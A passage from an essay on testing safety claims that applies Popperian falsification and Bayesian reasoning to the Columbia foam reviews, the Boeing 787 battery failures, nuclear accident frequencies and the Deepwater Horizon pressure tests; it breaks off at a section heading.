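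The Australian case shows how the method works. In February 2009, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil insulation. The officials did not ask for more information, which Rae and Alexander take as a strong sign that the officials' beliefs had not changed. The officials and their consultants then held a series of risk workshops. The resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety, although people had raised both earlier. Rae and Alexander call this "retrograde probative amnesia", because the risk assessment destroyed knowledge that the organisation already had. Two of the four Australian deaths were electrocutions involving the same kind of foil.

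However, their third question is a weak test of a single activity. In the worked example, a pass changes confidence by less than three points, which an outsider would hardly notice in anyone's behaviour, but the test is informative because a failure would have changed confidence by more than fifty. An activity is blind if no result would have changed anyone's mind, and a favourable result alone cannot show that. Cases where people explained away an unfavourable result are better evidence. Rae and Alexander found that people repeated tests until the tests passed, as the Deepwater Horizon crew did with their pressure tests, and examined bad news much more critically than good news. They also found that doubts disappeared as reports moved up the hierarchy.

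### The Columbia foam reviews

Foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank to prevent ice from forming. The designers required that the tank shed no debris, because a light press of a thumbnail could mark parts of the orbiter's heat shield. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged the heat shield on the first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam around one of the fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter. By October 2002 NASA knew of four flights on which this ramp had lost foam.

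| Flight | Foam lost at the left ramp | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Closed the matter after repairing the orbiter, without addressing the cause |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches across | Closed it after making small vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk"; another said it was not a safety issue |
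| STS-112, October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for an explanation, due only after the next launch |

On 31 October 2002 managers met to decide whether the next shuttle mission, STS-113, was ready to fly. NASA's headquarters safety office presented an estimate of 99 per cent for the probability that no foam would come off the area that had lost it on STS-112, although nobody had corrected the problem since that flight. The Board called the calculation "a sleight-of-hand effort". The estimate covered only 61 flights and left out the losses on STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. It also pooled the left ramp with the right one, which had never been seen to lose foam, and counted flights without usable pictures as flights without a loss. One loss among the 122 ramps on 61 flights is 0.8 per cent, which fits the estimate. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp in the 72 flights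 with usable pictures, or about 10 per cent.

Those seven losses include the one on Columbia's last flight and two earlier ones that NASA discovered only when the Board made it re-examine its old pictures. Excluding these three leaves four known losses in 71 flights, or nearly 6 per cent. If we treat the flights as independent, that record is about 17 times as probable at a true rate of 10 per cent as at 1 per cent. So NASA already had, in its own files, strong evidence against the estimate.

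The slides for the meeting also noted that lost foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights. But only flights that lost a large piece provide much evidence about what large pieces do, and NASA knew of just four such losses from this ramp. Even if one such loss in five destroyed an orbiter, four losses in a row would be harmless 41 per cent of the time. The four safe landings therefore favoured "always harmless" over "fatal one time in five" by a factor of only 2.4.

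Some safe shuttle landings should have lowered confidence that orbiters survive debris strikes. In December 1988 debris from a booster rocket hit the shuttle Atlantis, which landed with 707 marks on its heat shield and one tile missing. Its commander later told the Board that the heat might have burned through the orbiter without the thick aluminium plate at that spot. The landing was consistent with the claim that orbiters survive debris, just as the black raven was consistent with the claim about ravens. A strict falsificationist could correctly reply that the first flight had already refuted the claim that the tank met its requirement to shed no debris. But NASA then needed to know how dangerous the debris was, and no strike contradicted the claim that an orbiter would survive one until Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003.

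During Columbia's final flight, launch pictures showed that foam had hit the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. They believed that Crater exaggerated damage, and they were using it far outside the range of impacts it had been tested on, so they relied on their own judgement and concluded that the damage was tolerable. They had some reason to give the result little weight, because a program that usually predicts deep damage is poor at distinguishing it from shallow damage. But if a prediction of shallow damage would have reassured them, a prediction of deep damage should have lowered their confidence at least slightly. The engineers did have doubts, but Rae and Alexander conclude that the analysis did not change the beliefs of the managers who made the decisions.

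Managers could probably have obtained better evidence. People in the programme made three requests for pictures of the orbiter in space, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, and managers asked who was requesting the pictures instead of considering whether they were needed. The managers also required the engineers to prove that the strike had made the orbiter unsafe. If pictures could have shown the damage, the claim that Columbia could land safely met the moderate standard, but it failed the strong one because nobody obtained the pictures.

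Rae and Alexander classify five of the foam reviews and analyses as probatively blind. They concede that some of the Board's language suggests instead that managers knew about the risk and irresponsibly accepted it. The participants in the STS-113 review ended by calling the foam an "accepted risk", and if they understood how large the risk was, the review was reckless but not blind. The 99 per cent estimate favours Rae and Alexander's reading, since people who accept a risk on the basis of such a figure do not know how large it is.

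Rae and Alexander acknowledge that their study relies on hindsight. They chose accidents that investigators had examined in depth and counted only activities connected with the causes. The study therefore cannot show how often reviews that miss just as much are not followed by an accident. They also did not compare these organisations with safer ones, and they offer their explanations, such as a strong prior belief in safety or a lack of time to fix problems, as tentative hypotheses. They recommend studying ordinary operations, where researchers could examine how often safety activities lead to significant changes.

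The expected-posterior rule suggests one way to do this without waiting for an accident. Suppose an organisation applies the test from the worked example to 100 systems and is 90 per cent confident that each is safe. It should expect about five failures. The probability of seeing none is below 1 per cent if the systems are independent, and only 13 per cent even if all of them are safe. If no system ever fails, the organisation should therefore check whether its tests are capable of producing a failure.

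### The specimen claims under the Bayesian standard

The Bayesian standard admits more of the five specimen claims than strict falsifiability does.

| Claim | Strict standard | Bayesian standard | Evidence that would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The interlock never lets the door open while the beam is on. | Passes | Passes | An open door, or heavy wear inside the interlock |
| (b) The battery vents smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. | Fails | Passes | Smoke early in service |
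| (c) All credible hazards have been identified. | Fails as worded | Passes if assessors roughly agree on "credible" | A second team finding a hazard that the first team missed |
| (d) The system is acceptably safe. | Fails as worded | Fails until somebody sets a threshold | Incidents more frequent than the threshold allows |
| (e) Without this measure an accident will happen. | Fails | Passes the weak version | Years without an accident while the measure is absent |

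The advantage of the Bayesian standard is clearest for claim (b). One venting in the first 10,000 hours lowered the first assessor's confidence from 99 to 51 per cent, which would be too low to let the aircraft fly. She did not have to decide in advance which service records would count as refutations, though she had to assume how often a bad battery vents. When the rates are very small, it can be hard to collect enough flight hours for a clean record to mean much.

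For claim (c), the Bayesian standard can tolerate some vagueness. Suppose a second team searches for hazards independently. An assessor might give it a 50 per cent chance of finding a credible new hazard if the first list is incomplete, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one by mistake if the list is complete. If she was 80 per cent confident that the list was complete, a report of a new hazard would lower her confidence to 29 per cent. She and the developers can disagree about borderline cases and still agree that the report is bad news. But if the developers are free to decide afterwards that no new hazard was credible, the report is about equally probable whether or not the list is complete, so it doesn't change her confidence. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that about a fifth of accidents involve a hazard that safety work could reasonably have been expected to identify, so a missing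 hazard is a realistic possibility.

Claim (d) needs almost the same repair as under the strict standard. Someone must specify how much risk is acceptable before anyone can say how probable an incident is if the system is "acceptably safe". Under the Bayesian standard, though, the threshold can be a rate, which is how regulators usually write thresholds.

For claim (e), we can return to the prediction that someone will guess Herley's six-character password. His fifteen years without incident do not refute it, but they can lower its probability if the person who made it says roughly when the guess should come. If that person is 90 per cent confident and expects to wait 20 years on average, with the same risk each year, confidence should fall to 81 per cent after those fifteen years. With an expected wait of 1,000 years, it would fall only to 89.9 per cent. Both versions meet the weak standard.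 If acceptance requires at least 50 per cent confidence, the first version would drop below that level after 44 years without incident and the second after about 2,200, so nobody now alive could obtain the evidence needed to reject the second.

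## Can a claim about a very small probability be refuted?

Claim (b), that the battery vents smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, failed the strict standard because every possible service record has a nonzero probability under the claim. More data can make the record ever more improbable under the claim, but the record will never contradict it.

Popper took this problem seriously because physics is full of probability statements and physicists do reject some of them. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he accepted that logic alone cannot refute such a statement, so he proposed that scientists agree, as a methodological rule, to neglect extreme improbabilities. Under this rule, if an experiment keeps producing a result that a hypothesis makes extremely improbable, scientists should treat the hypothesis as refuted for practical purposes rather than explain the results as a string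 of accidents.

### Popper's rule applied to a safety claim

An assessor who adopts this rule chooses a threshold, such as one in 1,000, and a class of records whose total probability under claim (b) is below that threshold. She then replaces the claim with "No record in this class will occur". Observing any record in the class would contradict the new statement.

The assessor has to choose the class of outcomes carefully, because almost any record is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. If a machine jams once an hour on average, no number of jams over 10,000 hours is more probable than 10,000, yet the probability of exactly 10,000 is only 0.4 per cent. A rule that rejected the claimed rate whenever the observed count had a probability below 1 per cent would therefore reject it whatever the count. For a safety claim, a sensible class is "this many failures or more". She also has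 to choose the class before she sees the record, because afterwards somebody can always find a feature that looks like a remarkable coincidence.

A regulator who applies a threshold of one in 1,000 to 1,000 components that only just meet their claims may wrongly reject about one of them. A lower threshold reduces these mistakes but keeps bad components in service longer.

Popper's demand for a reproducible effect applies here too. For an airliner, the closest substitute for a repeated experiment is a second failure on a different aircraft.

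### The Boeing 787 batteries

This happened to the Boeing 787 in January 2013. On 7 January, a mechanic at Boston airport found heavy smoke and two flames coming from a lithium-ion battery on a parked Japan Airlines 787, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) records that the crew diverted to Takamatsu and that four passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the country's 787s the same day.

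During certification, Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. A stricter limit of once in a billion hours applied to venting with fire.

If ventings occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of them follows a Poisson distribution. With *m* for the expected number, the probability of exactly *n* is

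$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-m} m^n}{n!}$$

At the certified rate, *m* is 52,000 divided by ten million, or 0.0052. The probability of two or more ventings is then about 1.35 in 100,000.

A Bayesian also needs a rival rate, so we again assume that a bad battery vents once in 100,000 hours. That is 100 times the certified rate, so each venting counts 100 to 1 against the claim. The hours of flight count about 1.7 to 1 in its favour, because a bad battery would have been more likely to vent during them. Together, the two ventings and the flight hours give a likelihood ratio of about 6,000 to 1 against the claim (100 × 100 ÷ 1.7). The table compares the two methods for two assessors with different priors.

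| Ventings in 52,000 hours | Probability of at least that many under the claim | Popper's rule, threshold 1 in 1,000 | Confidence, starting from 99% | Confidence, starting from 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Claim stands | 99.4% | 99.994% |
| 1 | 0.5% | Claim stands | 62% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.00135% | Claim refuted | 1.6% | 63% |

Under Popper's rule, everyone reaches the same verdict whatever they believed beforehand, and nobody has to specify an alternative rate. But the only verdicts are "stands" and "refuted", so the rule can't show that evidence against a claim is building. After the Boston fire the claim still stood, although the first assessor's confidence in it had already fallen to 62 per cent. With a threshold of one in 100, a single venting would have refuted the claim, and there is no logical principle for choosing between the two thresholds.

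The Bayesian method changes confidence gradually, but the result depends on the prior. After two ventings the first assessor has almost given up the claim, while the second still thinks it more likely true than false. If both need 95 per cent confidence to accept the claim, however, neither would accept it. To stay above 95 per cent after both ventings, an assessor would have had to start above 99.999 per cent. The result also depends on the rival rate. A rival of one venting in a million hours gives a ratio of only about 95 to 1, while the rate that best fits the record, two in 52,000 hours, gives about 20,000 to 1.

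The calculation behind the certified figure gives no support to a prior of 99.99 per cent. GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, had made about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of similar construction and had no reports of failures. It used this record to calculate a failure rate at a confidence level of 60 per cent, which means that cells failing at exactly that rate would still produce a record with no failures 40 per cent of the time.

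The Japan Transport Safety Board pointed out that statisticians generally use 95 or 99 per cent. That criticism is fair, but it explains little of the error. Going from 60 to 95 per cent would have raised the estimate by a factor of 3.3, and the observed rate was about 400 times the certified one. The Board's other criticism matters more. The industrial cells contained different materials, and nobody had shown that they faced the same risk of overcharging or short circuits as cells in an aircraft. The NTSB adds that GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare how the two kinds of cell were used. (Which assumption about the battery itself failed is a further question.)

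Two incidents before the 787's approval in 2011 also provided less favourable evidence. A development battery caught fire in 2006 during work on the charger, and a cell in another development battery vented during a system test in 2009. A Bayesian would have to count both incidents but would give them less weight, since the companies changed the design after each one.

### Eight core melts in 15,000 reactor-years

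The nuclear industry has a longer record, but people disagree about how to count its accidents and which reactors they tell us about. Its estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the sequences of faults that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and calculate how often enough of them would fail together. The physicist Suvrat Raju compared the results with the accident record in a paper that he posted in 2014 and published in the journal *Science & Global Security* in 2016. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, took three designs that manufacturers were offering to India:

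| Reactor | Claimed frequency of core damage | Probability that the true rate is this low, Fukushima as three accidents | The same, Fukushima as one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR (Areva) | One in 1.4 million reactor-years | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | One in 2 million | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| VVER (Rosatom) | One in 10 million | 1 × 10⁻³¹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had operated for a total of 15,247 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Raju counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald, and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 1,900 reactor-years.

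To get the probabilities in the table, he started with a flat prior, which treats all rates up to some high limit as equally probable. He then updated it on the record using the Poisson formula. If *n* accidents have happened in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is at or below a claimed rate λ₀ is approximately

$$\frac{(\lambda_0 T)^{n+1}}{(n+1)!}$$

as long as λ₀*T* is small. For the EPR, λ₀*T* is 0.0108, meaning that a fleet as safe as Areva claimed would have had about a 1 per cent chance of a single core melt in the industry's whole history. Raising 0.0108 to the ninth power and dividing by 9! gives the first probability in the table. Raju warns readers not to treat these figures as precise. His point is that they remain tiny under any reasonable assumptions.

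Other researchers count fewer accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, treating Fukushima as one because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. They estimate one core melt in 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five accidents in roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years.

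Any of these counts would refute a claim of one in a million, but the choice of count matters for a more modest claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the estimated frequency of core damage to be below one in 10,000 reactor-years. If that had been the true rate, the probability of at least eight accidents would be about 0.02 per cent. With Raju's lower count of six it would be 0.5 per cent, and with Rose and Sweeting's four it would be 6 per cent. So whether the record refutes the claim under Popper's rule depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three, and on how much fuel must melt for an accident to count.

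### Old reactors and new designs

The obvious objection to Raju's test is that it uses old reactors to judge new ones. The Fukushima reactors started up in the 1970s, so their 2011 accident may reveal little about an EPR.

Raju tried to answer this objection by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained operating experience. He assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. Under this model, the probability that the EPR's figure is right rises from 5 × 10⁻²⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or to 1 × 10⁻¹¹ if Fukushima counts as one accident. To allow for regional differences, he also considered France, which had run its reactors for 1,874 reactor-years without a large release of radioactivity. Even assuming that French reactors are twice as safe as the rest, he found a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ that Areva's claim about large releases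 from the EPR is right.

The first check assumes much of what it is supposed to test. The manufacturers claim accident rates about 700 to 5,000 times lower than the rate in Raju's record, and the limit of 50 excludes that possibility from the start. Raju acknowledges that the limit affects the numbers. The model also gives all reactors operating at the same time the same accident rate, so it cannot represent a safe new design running beside dangerous old ones.

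Rose and Sweeting's study of two lists of accidents and lesser incidents provides some independent evidence on how quickly reactor safety improves. In one list, the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, an improvement by a factor of 2.5. The other list showed no clear improvement after about the first 500 reactor-years. However, both lists reflect what operators learned while running existing kinds of reactor, and a new design could improve safety more.

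We can also compare old estimates with the record of old reactors. The Rasmussen report of 1975, the first major American assessment, put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 reactor-years, which was about five to ten times too low by the counts above. Later studies of American and German reactors gave values from one in 250,000 to about one in 2,900, and the upper end of that range agrees with the record. So Raju goes too far in concluding that the record contradicts the whole method. If the EPR's estimate were too low by the same factor as the Rasmussen report's, an EPR core would still melt less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

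But the error could easily be larger for a new design. Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each generator failed independently with a probability of one in ten per year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. Suppose engineers have reduced the rate of core melts from known faults to one in ten million reactor-years, while unforeseen events such as this one cause one in 100,000. The true rate is then about one in 99,000, and further work on the known faults will hardly change it. The smaller the estimate, the more it depends on the analysts having thought of everything, which is claim (c).

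Raju adds an argument from insurance. If the figure for the VVER were right, insuring a reactor for the full compensation that Indian law allows, about 25 billion rupees, should cost around 2,500 rupees a year. Yet reactor suppliers resisted accepting even part of this liability, and Raju infers that they don't believe their own estimates. This is a natural inference for a Bayesian who measures belief by willingness to bet. But a company may also refuse liability because it fears years of litigation, so the argument is only suggestive.

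### What a record without failures supports

In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's nuclear plants over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". By the time Raju wrote, the plants had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident. Even if the true rate were one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the world average, there would be a 67 per cent chance of no major accident in that time.

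A simple rule shows how little a clean record proves. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in a time *T* is *e*^(−λ*T*). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, after *T* hours without a failure, we can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below three in *T* hours. India's 394 reactor-years support a rate below one in 131 reactor-years, a limit about 15 times the rate in Raju's worldwide record. Supporting Areva's figure for the EPR in the same way would take more than four million reactor-years without a core melt.

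The rule also works for separate trials, such as pulls on the door in claim (a). *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (Lee and Pawitan, 2020) gives the example of observing 1,000 ravens, all of them black. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of black ravens then runs from 0.996 to 1. The upper limit on non-black ravens is 3.7 in 1,000, rather than the rule's three, because the 5 per cent is divided between the two ends of the interval. The interval shrinks as the sample grows, but no finite sample reduces it to exactly 1.

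The guidance that Boeing followed sets a limit of about one per billion flight hours for failures likely to destroy the aircraft. Supporting this by testing alone takes three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. One system running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years. A single failure would increase the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

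Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among software engineers. One of them, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, calculates the probability that a system will keep running without failure. With a flat prior, a system that has run for *T* hours without failing has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, it would need to have already run for about a million hours without failing.

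Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined a possible way to avoid such long tests. Engineers could have separate teams write several versions of a program and arrange the system so that it fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently and only for an hour at a time, both would be down in about one hour in ten billion. But this calculation, like the one for the generators at Fukushima, depends on independence, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates. To show directly that joint failures are that rare, engineers would again have to test for billions of hours.

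So claims about very small probabilities, much like universal statements in Popper's account, are easier to refute than to support. Supporting the 787's certified rate with 95 per cent confidence would have taken 30 million hours without a venting, but two ventings in less than 0.2 per cent of that time were enough to discredit it. Such quick refutation is possible only when the claim is badly wrong, however. If the batteries had vented once in five million hours, twice the certified rate, the fleet would probably have flown for years before anyone noticed the discrepancy.

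### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing is rarely the only evidence, and a Bayesian can combine a clean record with what engineers already know about the design. The difficulty is choosing a prior, which has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Lee and Pawitan show that a flat prior has odd consequences, though it may look neutral. The French mathematician Laplace used one to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Given 2,190,000 sunrises, one for each day in 6,000 years, his answer was 0.9999995. The philosopher C. D. Broad later showed that the same prior gives a probability of zero to the statement that the sun will always rise, and that no number of sunrises can increase it. Similarly, an assessor with a flat prior over failure rates could never gain any confidence in claim (a), that the rate is exactly zero.

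Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach for software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than some value. She then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable answer.

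Suppose she wants to support a claimed rate *p*, and her analysis of the design makes her confident to degree θ that the true rate is at most ε, where ε is lower than *p*. The least favourable prior makes the clean record as unimpressive as possible. It puts the probability θ on the rate ε, because among the good rates this one is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining probability just above *p*, because a system that only just violates the claim is the hardest to expose. After *T* hours without a failure, her confidence that the rate is at most *p* must therefore be at least

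$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pT}}$$

In claim (b), *p* is one in ten million hours. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most one in 100 million hours.

| Hours without a venting | Guaranteed confidence in claim (b) |
|---|---|
| 52,000 | 90.04% |
| 1 million | 90.8% |
| 10 million | 95.7% |
| 30 million | 99.3% |

She reaches 95 per cent after about 8 million hours, compared with 30 million by the rule of three. She needs fewer hours because of her prior confidence that the battery is ten times better than the claim requires. If she had been 90 per cent confident only in the claim itself, ε would equal *p* and the formula would give 90 per cent however long she tested, because a bad battery might be only slightly worse than a good one.

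The radiographer who was 90 per cent confident in the interlock in claim (a) had the same problem. Ten thousand clean pulls raised her confidence above 99.999 per cent because she assumed that a faulty interlock would fail on one pull in a thousand. If a faulty interlock fails on only one pull in a million, the same record raises her confidence to 90.1 per cent.

The method is more useful for estimating the risk in the next hour. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system contains no fault of the relevant kind and so will never fail, but assumes nothing about the failure rate if it does contain one. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have caused one already, and a fault that causes very rare failures adds little risk. After *T* hours without a failure, the worst case is a fault that causes about one failure every *T* hours, so the probability of a failure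 in the next hour is at most about 0.04/*T*. To bring this below one in a billion, she needs about 39 million hours without a failure, compared with a billion under a flat prior. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would accumulate 39 million hours in 13 years.

That is still far too long for a test before certification. The result also depends on the 90 per cent confidence, which has to come from proofs or inspections of the design. The proof for seL4 was correct but did not cover timing leaks, so an assessor needs to check which kinds of fault a proof covers before basing such confidence on it.

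A single venting reduces the assessor's guaranteed confidence in claim (b) to zero, even if it comes after a billion clean hours. This is because one of the priors that agree with her statement about the claim puts the whole 90 per cent on a failure rate of exactly zero, which one venting refutes. Popper's rule is less harsh and would tolerate one venting in a billion hours. To keep any guaranteed confidence after a failure, she has to commit to more at the start, for example by stating how probable it is that the rate is low but not zero.

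## When a test fails, what has been refuted?

An open door refutes claim (a), about the interlock, only if auxiliary assumptions such as a working beam lamp are true. Let *C* be the claim, *A* all the auxiliary assumptions and *O* the predicted observation. The reasoning behind a failed test is then:

- If *C* and *A* are both true, *O* will happen.
- *O* did not happen.
- Therefore *C* and *A* are not both true.

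When a test fails, the claim may be false, one of the assumptions may be false, or both, and logic alone does not favour any of these. The 787's two battery failures, for example, showed that something was wrong with the reasoning behind the certified rate, but not what. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, although Duhem and Quine held rather different views.

### Duhem's thesis, Quine's thesis and Grünbaum's objection

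The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist can only test hypotheses in groups, and that when a prediction fails, "experiment does not show him the one that must be changed" (translation quoted by Mayo (1997) in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*). Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is diseased from the symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel.

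Duhem limited his thesis to physics, because a physicist's instruments rely on physical theories that may be in doubt, but he thought a physiologist could set his own theory aside while observing an animal. He also did not think every choice of which assumption to reject was equally reasonable. He expected physicists to decide by "good sense", which he did not reduce to a rule.

The American logician W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He held that our statements about the world are tested against experience together, "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman, 2019), and he included mathematics and logic among them. He also claimed that we can keep any statement, whatever we observe, if we change enough of the others.

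Adolf Grünbaum objected in "The Duhemian Argument" (1960) that this last claim doesn't follow from the logic of a failed test. The failure shows that *C* and *A* are not both true. To save *C*, its defender needs to replace *A* with an assumption *A′* that, together with *C*, implies the observed result. A defender can always produce a trivial *A′*, for example by changing the meaning of a word in the claim, but logic doesn't guarantee that a substantial one exists, so it has to be found case by case. Quine conceded in a letter to Grünbaum that the thesis as he had used it was probably trivial.

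Engineers need only the modest part of this debate, because nobody will revise arithmetic to save a safety claim and most instruments on an industrial site work by well-understood principles. Someone still has to decide, often within hours, whether an alarming reading comes from the system or the test.

### The Deepwater Horizon pressure tests

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. The safety claim was that this cement barrier was sound.

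Until then, the weight of a long column of heavy drilling mud had also held back the oil and gas. BP planned to replace much of the mud with far lighter seawater before the rig left. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the cement would then be the only physical barrier in the well. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, could serve as a backup only if the crew noticed a leak in time to close the valves. BP planned a single check on the cement, a negative pressure test.

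In this test, the crew deliberately reduces the pressure inside the well to see whether anything leaks in. At Macondo it worked as follows:

1. The crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud up from a depth of 8,367 feet to above the blowout preventer.
2. They closed a rubber ring in the preventer around the drill pipe. This was meant to isolate the well from the weight of the mud in the riser, the wide pipe that connects the preventer to the rig.
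3. They opened the drill pipe at the top to let the remaining pressure escape, then closed it and watched the gauge.

If the cement is sound, the pressure should stay at zero, and nothing should flow when the pipe is reopened. A little fluid comes out during the first release because compressed liquid expands. BP's investigators calculated that the well should have returned 3.5 barrels, according to gCaptain's *How AUVs Are Used To Spot Oil Plumes After A Spill*. Witnesses said it returned about 15.

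The Commission's main report, *Deep Water* (2011), gives the readings in pounds per square inch (psi):

| Attempt on the drill pipe | Lowest pressure reached | Pressure after closing the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 266 | 1,262 |
| Second | 0 | At least 773 |
| Third | 0 | 1,400 |

After the first attempt, the crew noticed that the fluid level in the riser had dropped. They concluded that fluid was leaking down past the rubber ring. They tightened the ring and refilled the riser, but the pressure came back.

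Members of the Transocean crew then proposed another explanation, the "bladder effect". They suggested that the heavy mud in the riser was pressing on the closed rubber ring, which was passing the pressure on to the fluid below. If so, the drill pipe could show pressure even though the cement was holding.

BP's two well site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, decided to repeat the test on the kill line, a narrow pipe beside the riser that enters the well below the rubber ring. Crews normally use it to pump in heavy mud during an emergency. The crew opened the kill line and watched it for half an hour. Nothing flowed, but the gauge on the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. They accepted the test as a pass. In its 2014 findings, which appear in Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II*, a federal court put the end of the testing at 7:55 p.m., three hours after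 it began. It found that the crew should have concluded from the anomalies that the test had failed, or even that the well was open to the reservoir.

The crew went on replacing mud with seawater. Less than two hours later, oil and gas reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people.

The drill-pipe readings showed that the claim that the cement was sound and the assumptions behind the test could not all be true. Those assumptions included that the rubber ring sealed the well and that only a leak could raise the pressure. The crew kept the claim and gave up the assumption about what could raise the pressure. That choice was logically permissible, so criticism of it has to rest on something other than logic.

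### Popper's reply

Popper accepted that researchers test whole systems of statements, so he proposed that they agree before a test which statements count as background knowledge. If the prediction fails, they blame the claim under test unless somebody gives a specific reason to question the background knowledge. The agreement is provisional, since anyone may later test a background statement separately.

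In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper described a way to narrow down the blame. If two systems of statements differ in only one hypothesis, and an experiment refutes one system and strongly corroborates the other, it is reasonable to blame that hypothesis. On the rig, one system would have combined the usual assumptions about pipes, seals and gauges with a sound cement barrier, and the other would have combined them with leaking cement. Only the second predicts that pressure will return each time the crew releases it.

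BP did not prepare its crew for such a comparison. On the morning of the test, its engineers were still changing the procedure. They had considered two tests at different stages, but John Guide, the onshore team leader, decided on one and later said there had never been a plan for more. The crew first saw the final instructions at 11 a.m., and the National Commission found that they lacked basic information about how to run the test. If the instructions had required zero pressure on both the drill pipe and the kill line, the crew could not have called 1,400 psi a pass without openly violating them.

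The instructions specified the kill line, so moving to it was not itself an attempt to escape the plan. The crew's mistake was to treat the new result as a replacement for the earlier ones instead of requiring it to agree with them.

Popper's rule that an extra assumption must make the whole system more testable also applies to excuses for a failed test. The excuse must have testable consequences beyond the result it was invented to explain. The discovery of Neptune is a famous success. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found it there. Gershman uses the case to show that an assumption added to save a theory can also lead to a discovery.

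The crew's first explanation, a leak past the rubber ring, met Popper's requirement. It implied that the fluid level in the riser would fall, and the level had fallen. It also implied that the pressure would stay at zero once the crew had stopped the leak, but the pressure didn't stay there. So the leak may have contributed to the first reading but could not explain the later ones.

### Could the crew have tested the bladder effect?

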